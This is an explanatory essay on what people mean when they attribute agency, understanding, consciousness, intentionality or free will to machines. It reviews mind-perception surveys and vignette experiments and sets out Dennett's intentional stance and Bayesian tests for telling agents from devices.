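# What people track when they attribute agency to machines: explanation, understanding, consciousness or intentionality

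## The terms and the question

People often describe machines with words for human action, saying that a chess engine "tried" a sacrifice or that a chatbot "refused" a request. In psychology, attributing agency to a machine means judging that it can act toward goals, whether or not it can. Experimental psychologists study what leads people to make this judgement, and philosophers of mind and action study what a machine would need in order to have agency.

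Suppose a manufacturer hands its ordering over to an AI purchasing agent, a program that can place orders, track deliveries and end contracts without human approval. After one supplier delivers late three times, the program cancels the contract, and the staff say that it "decided" to drop the supplier.

They could mean at least four things. A buyer may mean only that the program's goals explain the cancellation, since it works to keep the production line stocked and an unreliable supplier threatens that. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting a system in this way, as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, the intentional stance.) The warehouse manager may mean that the program understood how late parts lead to an idle line and why a fourth order would probably be late too. Someone else may mean that the program was fed up, or at least that the late deliveries mattered to it.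 An accountant might mean that states inside the program represented the supplier, so that the cancellation was directed at that firm and the firm's name was more than a string of characters.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the deliveries were late because the program had sent out the wrong warehouse address, its goals still explain the cancellation, but it hardly understood the situation. A program could track every cause of the delay and feel nothing about them. A one-line spreadsheet rule, "cancel after three late deliveries", would have produced the same cancellation with much simpler internal processing.

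### The terms

In the broadest sense of agency, anything that brings about a change is an agent, including rain that washes out a road. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, for the performance of intentional actions, which are done on purpose and typically for a reason (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Agency*). If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, only turning on the light is intentional. Some philosophers also accept a more basic kind of agency, which they find in a bacterium that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to stay alive. Experimenters may mean more by the word. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) uses it for the capacities to act intentionally and to do so in free, rational, deliberate or morally responsible ways. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the purchasing program "has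 agency" while agreeing on every fact about it.

Intentionality, the most easily misread of the terms, is the property of being about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of the belief that today is rainy, which is about today's weather. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. The target need not exist, since one can admire Sherlock Holmes. Intending to do something is only one of many mental states with this property, which also include beliefs, hopes and hatreds. A person who believes that it is raining is not thereby doing anything on purpose. So whether the program cancelled the contract on purpose is a separate question from whether any of its states were about the supplier, even though many theories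 of acting on purpose appeal to beliefs and desires, which are about things.

"Consciousness" covers at least two properties, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to smell coffee or to have a pain. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. In Block's example, you are deep in conversation when you realise, at noon, that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, you experienced the noise all along, but it only became available for you to think about and act on at noon.

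The reverse case, access without experience, is imaginary. Patients with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when an experimenter makes them guess, they can reliably tell a vertical line from a horizontal one. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt such guesses at will, so that the information comes to mind without any visual experience. The purchasing program uses its delivery records to plan and to write reports, which is at least close to access. It remains open whether there is anything it is like to be the program. It also remains open whether the program is sentient, meaning that it can sense and feel, and especially that it can have good and bad experiences. The colleague who thinks the late deliveries "mattered" to the program is talking about sentience.

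Understanding requires more than having the right answer. You can see that it is raining without knowing why. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), understanding why the coffee spilled requires connecting the spill with something else, such as your knee knocking the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding what words mean from the kinds of understanding that epistemologists mostly study. A program might understand language without understanding why things happen, or the reverse. Understanding also differs from the feeling of having understood, which a conspiracy theorist can have without understanding.

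Free will is, roughly, the capacity to choose among options and control what one does. A diner exercises it when she picks the soup under no pressure and could have picked the salad. Philosophers dispute what this control requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) returns to two candidates, the freedom to do otherwise and the power to determine one's own actions, and many philosophers have tested their accounts by asking whether an agent who fits them would be morally responsible. Ordinary usage seems less demanding. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and found that people, especially educated Americans, centre free will on choosing in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraint. The results were inconclusive on whether people also require consciousness.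 The definition should not include consciousness from the start, because that would prejudge a question that experiments can investigate.

### What moves a judgement and what makes it true

Why the staff say that the program decided is a psychological question, while whether it did decide, and what would make that so, is a philosophical one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people humanise AI, insists on this separation. It argues that people can attribute capacities to a system whether or not it has them, and that whether an attribution is warranted has to be settled separately for each capacity. The review cites a film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which a few geometric shapes move about a screen. Viewers describe pursuit, conflict and fear, though the shapes feel nothing. The review also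 cites evidence that people attribute more consciousness to language models the more often they use them, though how often someone uses a program cannot affect whether it feels anything.

A belief with a poor cause may also be true, as when someone hears a garden sprinkler, concludes that it is raining, and happens to be right. If the staff call the program a decider only because its emails contain the word "I", that is a reason to discount their testimony, but it does not show that the program decides nothing.

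Philosophers also disagree about what would make attributions of agency true. Instrumentalists such as Dennett hold that it is appropriate to credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so yields successful predictions. Realists require the system to have the right internal states, with the right contents, which surveys of bystanders cannot detect. Surveys still have some philosophical use, because theorists of free will often appeal to common intuitions as evidence, and a theorist whose account departs from those intuitions should explain where ordinary people go wrong.

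### When one concept stands in for another

When people say that a machine has free will, they may mean that it is conscious. *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, observes that theorists from rival camps tend to agree that free will requires consciousness, but that few explain why. The link might be indirect. For example, free will might require deliberation, which happens to depend on consciousness in humans. A robot that deliberated without any experience would then still have free will. Or the link might be direct, so that a creature with no experience lacks free will however well it deliberates. The paper proposes testing this with imaginary robots or aliens that behave just as we do and have the other relevant capacities, but have no experience.

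The claim that free will is a stand-in for consciousness goes further than either kind of link. One concept is a stand-in for another if judgements about the second settle whether people apply the first. A necessary condition is not enough for this. For example, people must be old enough to get a driving licence, but they must also pass a test. Similarly, people could regard consciousness as necessary for free will and still require something more before attributing free will.

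So for free will to be a stand-in for consciousness, three conditions have to hold:

1. Judgements of free will move when experimenters vary whether the system is conscious.
2. They do not move when experimenters vary its other capacities and hold its consciousness fixed.
3. They serve the same purposes as judgements of consciousness.

The third condition is needed because two judgements can be correlated and still serve different purposes. People ask whether something is conscious when they want to know, for instance, whether it can suffer, while free will has more to do with blame. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest that people consider the agent's capacity for choice when they judge an immoral act, and this capacity is close to what Lam and Yeung found most people mean by free will. If the staff used "it has free will" to decide whether to blame the program for a ruined supplier, and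 "it is conscious" to decide whether shutting it down would wrong it, the first phrase would not be a substitute for the second.

The rival hypothesis is that judgements of free will stand in for judgements of intelligence. It has the same form, with three conditions. Judgements of free will must change when experimenters vary how intelligent the system is. They must not change when experimenters hold intelligence fixed and vary other capacities, including consciousness. They must also serve the same purposes as judgements of intelligence, such as deciding which tasks to entrust to the system.

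Four versions of the purchasing story would test the two hypotheses. They vary whether the program has experiences, and whether it weighs the consequences of losing a supplier or merely counts late deliveries. If people treat free will as a stand-in for consciousness, they should attribute it equally to both programs that have experiences, and attribute little to the one that weighs consequences without having experiences. The intelligence hypothesis predicts that they will attribute it to the programs that weigh consequences, with or without experiences. If both changes matter, both hypotheses are wrong, and people base their attributions of free will on consciousness and intelligence together.

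### How to read the experiments

A test of this kind is a vignette experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a short story, which vary in only one respect, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because only chance determines who reads which version, a reliable difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to the difference in the story.

In their first study, Björnsson and Shepherd gave 151 online participants one of four stories about a humanoid machine living among people. In one pair of stories, the machine was either deterministic, so that the same inputs would produce the same behaviour every time, or indeterministic, so that they might not. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement that the machine probably has a conscious mental life, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 4 as neutral. The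 average was 2.54 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the indeterministic one. Even the higher average is barely above neutral, so where the averages fall on the scale matters as well as the difference between them.

Effect sizes express differences on a common scale. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread within a group. The standard deviation here was about 1.7 points, so a difference of 1.63 gives a *d* of roughly 1. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in answers associated with the experimental change, after excluding variation due to any other changes in the design. Here it was .197, or about a fifth. By the usual rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the corresponding values of partial eta squared are .01, .06 and .14.

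The other pair of stories varied whether scientists could predict and steer the machine. Consciousness ratings averaged 3.22 for the controllable machine and 3.72 for the other, a *d* of about 0.25 and a partial eta squared of .015. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.4 points less consciousness for the controllable machine to 0.4 points more. The second condition on a stand-in requires evidence that judgements of free will do not change. An experiment provides that evidence only if its interval is narrow and close to zero, which usually takes many participants.

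Mediation analysis tests whether an intermediate variable accounts for one variable's effect on another. Nahmias and colleagues used it in a study of 278 students, who read that humanoid robots were conscious or that they merely appeared to be. The conscious description raised ratings of free will by .31 of a point on a seven-point scale, a small effect (partial eta squared works out to about .014). It also raised ratings of social emotions such as guilt and pride by .40, basic emotions such as fear by .59, and sensations such as smell by .91. With the description held constant, each extra point on those three scales was associated with .37, .19 and .04 of a point more free will. Multiplying each scale's increase by its association with free will gives about .15, .11 and .04, which together make up nearly all of the original .31. The description's remaining effect was .0034, indistinguishable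 from zero. Statisticians call this full mediation, and the two emotion scales accounted for most of it.

The figures do not settle whether attributing emotions to robots leads people to attribute free will to them. The researchers randomised the description each participant read, but not the ratings of emotion. The same figures could arise if some participants are generous to robots in general and rate them high on both emotion and free will, or if participants first conclude that the robots are free and then infer that they have feelings. The description of conscious robots also explicitly included emotions, so the experiment changed emotion and the rest of consciousness together. To separate them, an experimenter would have to compare responses to robots described as seeing colours and feeling pain but having no emotions with responses to robots described as having all three.

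## How people divide up the mental capacities of machines

An employee might accept that the purchasing program had a plan but deny that it was fed up. If many people divide mental capacities this way, the division should appear in how they rate different beings. Psychologists look for it with factor analysis, a family of statistical methods used to find capacities whose ratings rise and fall together across many beings.

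Suppose participants rate a frog, a dog, a man, a robot and God on hunger, fear, planning and memory. The frog, the dog and the man get high ratings for both hunger and fear, while the robot and God get low ones. The ratings for planning and memory also resemble each other, but they put the beings in a different order, with God at the top and the frog at the bottom. Two scores for each being, called factors, can then replace the four ratings with little loss of information. A capacity's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. A loading near 1 means the capacity follows the factor closely, and a loading near 0 means they are unrelated. Researchers name each factor after the capacities that load highest on it, so a name like "experience" or "agency" is their interpretation of what those capacities have in common.

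### Two dimensions or three

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) applied the method to 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a seven-week fetus and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expressions and babbling. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, and the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on it.

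The mental capacities fell into two factors, experience and agency. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that Kismet scored between the chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl on agency, and about the same as the dead woman on experience.

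The two scores were also linked to different moral judgements. Respondents thought that characters with more agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of .82, against .22 for experience). They found it more painful to imagine harming characters with more experience (.85, against .26 for agency). This is some evidence that people use judgements of agency and experience for different purposes, which matters for whether one could substitute for the other.

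Gray and colleagues report that experience accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8 percent, but these percentages describe the factors before rotation, a step in which analysts turn the axes so that each capacity loads mainly on one factor. After rotation, each factor accounts for about 48 percent, a figure obtained by squaring and adding the loadings in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Before rotation, the first factor is close to a single scale from no mind to a full human mind. This scale captures most of the differences among the 13 characters, so it is unsurprising that some psychologists have defended a one-dimensional model.

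Consciousness loaded almost equally on experience (.71) and agency (.69), so it doesn't fit clearly under either factor. The survey described it as "having experiences and being aware of things", which conflates what Block calls phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object that this kind of survey cannot show how people divide up the mind. Each respondent considered one capacity at a time, so nobody had to think about how joy relates to pain. People may rank the characters similarly on joy and pain yet regard the two as quite different sorts of capacity. They instead asked each participant to rate a single being on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In the first study, 405 US adults rated either a beetle or a robot. A later study, with 431 participants,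 covered 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

Three factors appeared every time. The "body" factor included hunger, pain and fear, the "heart" factor included pride, guilt and telling right from wrong, and the "mind" factor included remembering, seeing and working toward a goal. The original experience items split between body and heart, and the original agency items split between heart and mind. But when Weisman and colleagues went back to having people compare characters in pairs, they found agency and experience again, even with all 40 capacities. The longer list of capacities therefore cannot by itself explain the change from two dimensions to three. It also matters whether people are thinking about how beings differ or about which capacities go together.

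Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, but with different contents. In the paper's first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents on 28 capacities. The dimensions were affect (hunger, pain, anger and joy), moral and mental regulation (values, obligations, deliberating and choosing), and reality interaction (perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating). The table shows which dimension some capacities belonged to in each study.

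| Capacity | Gray and colleagues | Weisman and colleagues | Malle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling pain | Experience | Body | Affect |
| Remembering | Agency | Mind | Reality interaction |
| Moral capacities | Agency | Heart | Moral and mental regulation |
| Planning or pursuing goals | Agency | Mind | Moral and mental regulation |
| Being conscious | Both, almost equally | Body | Not included |
| "Having free will" | Not included | Body | Not included |
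| "Choosing freely" | Not included | Not included | Moral and mental regulation |

The last two rows concern free will. In the study of beetles and robots, participants who credited a being with free will also tended to credit it with consciousness, hunger and pain, whereas "making choices" correlated with seeing and remembering. Weisman and colleagues suggest that "free will" made participants think of creatures that move of their own accord. Malle's phrase, "choosing freely", correlated with deliberation and values. So people's answers about a machine's freedom may depend on which of these phrases the experimenter uses.

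The first pattern does not prove that free will is a stand-in for consciousness. Half the participants rated an insect and half rated a machine, so any capacity that people readily grant to animals and deny to machines will load on the same factor as hunger. "Doing computations", which people grant to machines, loaded strongly and negatively on that factor (−.73). When the researchers widened the set to 21 entities, free will loaded on all three factors, at .60 on body, .42 on heart and .38 on mind.

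There is probably no single correct number of dimensions. A dimension can appear only if the list has enough items to reveal it, and the original 18 capacities included none for seeing or hearing. The number also depends on the question. When Malle asked 159 people which capacities they would want a robot to have, the answers suggested five dimensions, with positive feelings separate from negative ones and moral capacities separate from social understanding. A family could want a home robot that feels gratitude but never anger, even if they think any robot capable of one would be capable of the other. Different statistical rules for when to stop adding dimensions also give different numbers. For another of Malle's samples, two common rules suggested between 6 and 13 dimensions, while a stricter one, which compares the results with those from randomly shuffled data, suggested three or four.

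### What "agency" means in these studies

In this research, "agency" means a set of rated capacities, including memory and morality, whereas philosophers use the word for acting intentionally. A cat stalking a bird acts on purpose but cannot tell right from wrong, and a hard drive stores information but does nothing on purpose. Malle similarly objects that the rated items are a mixture, and that memory, morality and recognising emotions are not obviously agentic.

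The mixture can mislead when researchers turn it into a short questionnaire. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, describe agency as the ability to plan and act. To check whether their descriptions of a machine had changed its perceived agency, they asked participants about its self-restraint, its ability to tell right from wrong and its memory. A participant could think the machine plans very well and still give it a low score. Self-restraint is especially awkward for machines because the original survey defined it as restraint over "desires, emotions, or impulses". If a program has no impulses, it has nothing to restrain, however well it pursues its goals. A low agency rating therefore does not show that people think a machine lacks goals.

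### Belief without feeling

Besides collecting ratings on many scales, researchers can look for divisions in people's judgements by asking which sentences about a machine or a company sound acceptable. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) did this with an imaginary firm, Acme Corporation. According to Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, participants accepted that Acme "believes that its profit margin will soon increase" and that it "intends to release a new product", but balked at saying that it was "getting depressed" or "experiencing great joy". Knobe and Prinz took this to mean that ordinary people distinguish states that involve phenomenal consciousness from states that do not.

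However, a corporation is a difficult test case. Sytsma and Machery (2008) point out in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that the experiment compared a group with individuals. Companies also behave differently from people. Participants may have refused to call Acme depressed because nothing a company does looks like depression, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they think about experience. A fair test would keep behaviour the same and change something else.

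The philosopher Bryce Huebner (2010) came closer to this by describing a robot that acts exactly like a human being. Participants were willing to say that the robot believes triangles have three sides, but they resisted saying that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. Huebner also varied whether the being had a human or a robot body, and whether a brain or a computer processor controlled it. These changes hardly affected belief ratings, but people were most willing to attribute feeling to a being with both a human body and a human brain. People attributed belief more readily than feeling, but a sizeable minority still attributed feeling to a being controlled by a processor. Of 25 people who read about a human body controlled by a processor, 11 agreed that it could feel pain, 8 disagreed and 6 were neutral.

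People may not divide mental states the way philosophers do. Philosophers usually treat seeing red and feeling pain as equally clear cases of phenomenal consciousness. But when Sytsma and Machery described a simple robot called Jimmy to lay participants, they said that it saw red but denied that it felt pain. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009), Sytsma and Machery conclude that ordinary people do not share the philosophers' concept. They propose that people have in mind something closer to valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, which pain has and seeing a red box ordinarily lacks.

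Sytsma (2018) explains in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* that philosophers often say we should believe in phenomenal consciousness because its existence is obvious before any theorising. If it were that obvious, we would expect lay people to sort mental states roughly as philosophers do. How lay people sort them also affects how to interpret experiments on machines. If Sytsma and Machery are right, a participant who says that a robot is not conscious might mean only that it cannot suffer or enjoy anything.

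The main reply is that "sees red" can mean either having a visual experience of red or simply detecting that something is red, as a camera-guided sorting machine might. Brian McLaughlin and David Rose defend this reply in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, using the example of butterflies. A butterfly can see that a flower is yellow, but McLaughlin and Rose believe it has no experiences. If participants took the question about Jimmy to be about detection, they could consistently say that it saw red without having any experience. Sytsma and Machery answer that an ambiguous question should have split the participants, yet most agreed that Jimmy saw red. McLaughlin and Rose respond that the story leads nearly everyone to the detection reading. They also doubt that valence can replace experience, because a state could hardly be pleasant or unpleasant for someone if being in it felt like nothing.

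This last point is persuasive about what pleasure is, but it does not show that people have a general concept that covers both pain and seeing red. Someone can know that pain hurts without ever having grouped it with seeing red. The reply about ambiguity does weaken the argument from Jimmy, though. It applies equally to the finding of Weisman and colleagues that people readily credit robots with seeing things and sensing temperatures, since "sensing" can mean only detecting, which a thermometer does. The evidence shows that people separate perception from pain when they think about machines, but it does not settle whether they lack a concept of phenomenal consciousness or merely were not using it.

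### How much mind people grant to real systems

Kismet and Jimmy are very different from the systems that people now use. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US participants to rate 14 real AI systems and 12 other entities. Each participant rated 13 of the 26. The agency score was the average of two ratings from 0 to 100, one for making plans and working towards goals and one for self-control. The experience score was the average of the ratings for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure.

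The AI systems' average agency ratings ranged from 21.9 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39.4 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock was rated 4.0 and an adult human 93.7. ChatGPT was near the middle of the AI systems, and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car was somewhat higher, at about the same level as a chicken. The AI systems' experience ratings were much lower, from 4.9 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.9 for Jennie, and ChatGPT's was not measurably higher than the rock's. This ordering suggests that a lifelike body and a role as a companion increase perceived feeling more than skill does, although the systems differed in too many ways to isolate a cause.

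The entities' moral ratings differed from their mental ones. Participants also rated how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Ladak and colleagues call the average of these two ratings moral agency. The self-driving car scored 54.6, statistically indistinguishable from a chimpanzee, perhaps because people had in mind the damage a car can do. ChatGPT was about level with a cat. Cicero, which ranked first for mental agency, came third from last among the AI systems. Participants saw only a picture and two sentences about each entity, and many were unfamiliar with some of the systems. Cicero's high mental agency rating may partly reflect its description, which mentions negotiation and deception.

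Direct survey questions about consciousness have produced less uniform results. In a nationally representative US survey cited by Ladak and colleagues, Anthis and colleagues (2024) found that 10 percent of people believed ChatGPT was sentient and 20 percent believed at least some existing AI was. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 for probabilities. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience was 1 percent among the researchers and 5 percent among the public. The medians rose to 25 and 30 percent for 2034, and to 70 and 60 percent for 2100. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), however, found that a majority of their participants were willing to grant large language models some possibility of experience.

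These results conflict less than they seem to. The public's median estimate of the probability that AI has experiences now was 5 percent, so at least half of those who gave an estimate put it at 5 percent or more. The same answers could be summarized by saying that the public thinks AI experience is unlikely, or that most people give it some chance. The mean was 16 percent because a minority gave much higher figures.

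Much of the remaining variation in answers comes from the form of the question. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT probably feels nothing, but would not rule it out, will say no if asked yes or no whether it is sentient, but might say 5 percent if asked for a probability. If asked to what extent ChatGPT can feel pain, she may well answer zero, because the scale measures how much it feels and her doubt is about whether it feels anything. If researchers count everyone who does not completely exclude experience, she is part of the majority that attributes some experience to ChatGPT.

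The wording of the questions also matters. Ladak and colleagues asked only about pain and pleasure, which people are most reluctant to attribute to machines. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience to include perceiving as well as feeling. If lay people think about perception as they did in Jimmy's case, this wider definition should draw more agreement.

Ladak and colleagues describe a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its responses to three short prompts. Survey respondents who read only a two-sentence description of a chatbot may therefore attribute less mind to it than regular users do.

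People's views about what a machine could do without subjective experience may also affect whether they think it is conscious. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI could match human performance in various jobs without such experience. Most of the public thought that AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of the AI researchers thought required it. Someone who holds the public's view and sees a program do one of these jobs well has a reason to conclude that the program is conscious, whereas most of the researchers would conclude only that it is capable.

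## Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

The buyer who said the purchasing program "decided" meant only that the program's goals explain the cancellation. Some philosophers think a system can count as an agent if its goals explain its behaviour well enough. The best-known such view is Dennett's, which begins with a question about prediction.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From what he calls the physical stance, she would find out the state of every circuit and use the laws of physics to trace her move's effects through the machine until it printed a reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. The physical stance is more useful when something goes wrong, since anyone can predict that an unplugged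 computer will not reply.

From the design stance, she would ignore the circuits and rely on what the machine is designed to do. If she had the program, she could follow its instructions by hand and work out the machine's move. People take this stance towards an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Predictions made this way fail if a part malfunctions. They were also impractical for the best chess computers of 1971, which were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the program.

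From the intentional stance, she treats the computer as a rational player. She assumes that it has the goal of checkmating her and information about where the pieces stand, and she works out which move would be best. If the computer would later lose a rook by taking her knight, she predicts that it will not take the knight. This method is riskier than the others, because the program may have weaknesses that a rational player would not have. It also rarely singles out one move. But in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, so it still narrows the possibilities a great deal. The same person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when she rewrites its program and the physical stance when she repairs it.

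In 1971 Dennett used the name "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict in this way, but declined to say that such systems really have beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) claims that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Since many theories explain acting on purpose by the agent's beliefs and desires, the claim extends naturally to agency.

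The definition could include everything. One could correctly predict that a lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because people already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. He accepts a thermostat as an intentional system, though of the most meagre kind. One can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, but it has only about half a dozen "beliefs", and the same mechanism could control the speed of a train if it had a different sensor and switch.

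Suppose engineers gave a thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Its internal organisation would have to become much more complicated, and it would become harder to use for anything except heating its room. Dennett does not think real belief begins at any particular point in this process, and he treats the difference between a thermostat and a person as a very large difference of degree.

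### Whether the agent is in the eye of the beholder

An engineer who understands a thermostat does not need to credit it with beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked what would follow if Martians understood us as well as engineers understand thermostats, and could predict every human movement from physics alone. If having beliefs just means that attributing beliefs to a thing is useful for predicting what it does, humans would seem to have beliefs from our point of view but not from the Martians'.

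Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the same order with different movements and different words, and the market would have reacted in the same way. If the Martians do not see that these physically different events are interchangeable, they have overlooked a fact about the world. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but their choice does not determine how well it works.

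Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more precise with an idea from information theory. A picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, can be described dot by dot in a bit map, which takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars, it can be described by a much shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on", followed by a list of the stray dots. As the number of stray dots grows, so does the list, until the message is no shorter than the bit map. By this criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

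Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to show that the same holds for agents. The game is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. That rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Patterns of cells can form a computer that runs a chess program, though this might take some ten trillion cells. To predict the program's next move, someone who knew only the rule would have to calculate the state of all those cells through a vast number of steps, while someone who recognised a chess player could look for a good move. The chess player is nothing more than the cells, but recognising it provides a far shorter description of what they will do.

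This is a good answer to the charge that an observer can find agents wherever she likes, but it still leaves some role for the observer. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Each predicts her behaviour well over the years, with some mistakes, but they disagree about certain cases, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. Likewise, if one manager predicted the purchasing program well by assuming that it aims to cut costs, and another did equally well by assuming that it aims to keep the production line running, there might be no fact about which goal it really has.

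### What agency consists in, or evidence for it

On Dennett's view, being an agent consists in being well explained as one. Alternatively, the success of the explanation could be evidence that the system has some further capacity. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses such explanations to argue that AI systems could have free will, but leaves both readings open. He illustrates the second with a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not itself the ability to drive. Similarly, the success of explanations that appeal to gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

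The readings agree as long as the observer has only behaviour to go on, but they can differ once she looks inside the system. If explanatory success is only evidence of agency, facts about the mechanism can outweigh it. But if agency consists in being predictable as an agent, any system that is predictable in this way is an agent, whatever its mechanism.

List notes that, on either reading, the existence of a low-level mechanism is not by itself an objection to attributing agency. A description of someone's neurons does not make it false that she voted for a party because she liked its policies. Likewise, a description of a program's code does not by itself show that the program is not an agent. So a critic has to point to something specific about the mechanism that is incompatible with agency.

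The evidential reading also faces the difficulty of saying what the further capacity is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a demanding answer. He held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in a person's behaviour reflects a matching pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett objects that the success of everyday psychology does not show that the brain contains such a pattern. Many small processes can produce an orderly pattern that none of them has individually, much as the principles of aerodynamics govern the shape of a bird's wing without being written down anywhere in the bird. The evidential reading therefore needs a less demanding account of what goes on inside an agent, perhaps that the system has some general way of working out which actions serve its goals.

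### Beating the rival explanations

Both readings need a stricter test than prediction alone. People correctly predict a thermostat's behaviour by treating it as an agent, but the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" works just as well. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes a unity condition: an explanation by beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that no single mechanical description covers.

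Bennett illustrates it with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The link between stimulus and movement explains all of this behaviour, so there is no reason to say that the creature wants food. Another animal might dig in one place, give chase in another and climb in a third, in response to quite different sights and smells. In each situation the animal can do something that is likely to get it food, and we cannot say what the situations have in common without mentioning food-getting. The thermostat fails this test, but a strong chess computer seems to pass, because its moves in thousands of different positions have little in common except that they help it to win.

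Without such a test, people could mistake the naturalness of treating something as an agent for evidence that it is one. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, quotes a late warning of Dennett's that people's inclination to take the intentional stance towards machines that talk sensibly is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". If people would take the stance in any case, their taking it shows little about whether it explains the machine better than the alternatives.

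An observer can also calculate how well agency explains a system's behaviour compared with the alternatives. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) distinguish two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis directly specifies which outputs follow which inputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts the outputs that would best serve it, with some allowance for mistakes. The observer works out how probable each hypothesis makes the behaviour she has seen, then takes one weighted average of these probabilities over all the agent hypotheses (*A*) and another over all the device hypotheses (*D*). If she initially thought the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives *A*/(*A* + *D*) as the probability that the system is an agent. Otherwise, she multiplies her initial odds that it is an agent by *A*/*D*.

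Suppose a cart carries parts through a warehouse to the packing station. An observer wonders whether it seeks out the station or just follows a fixed route. She initially thinks the fixed route is nine times as likely, so her odds for "agent" are 1 to 9. Then a pallet blocks an aisle, and the cart takes another aisle to the station. She judges that a goal-seeker is eight times as likely to take this detour as a fixed-route device, which would take it only through a lucky malfunction. Her odds become 8 to 9. A second detour around a different obstacle raises them to 64 to 9, and a third raises them to 512 to 9, or about 57 to 1. She should now be 98 percent confident that the cart is an agent.

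She can multiply by eight for each detour only if each one is new evidence. If the same pallet had blocked the same aisle on all three days, a device with one stored detour could have produced all three detours, and she would have learned little from the last two.

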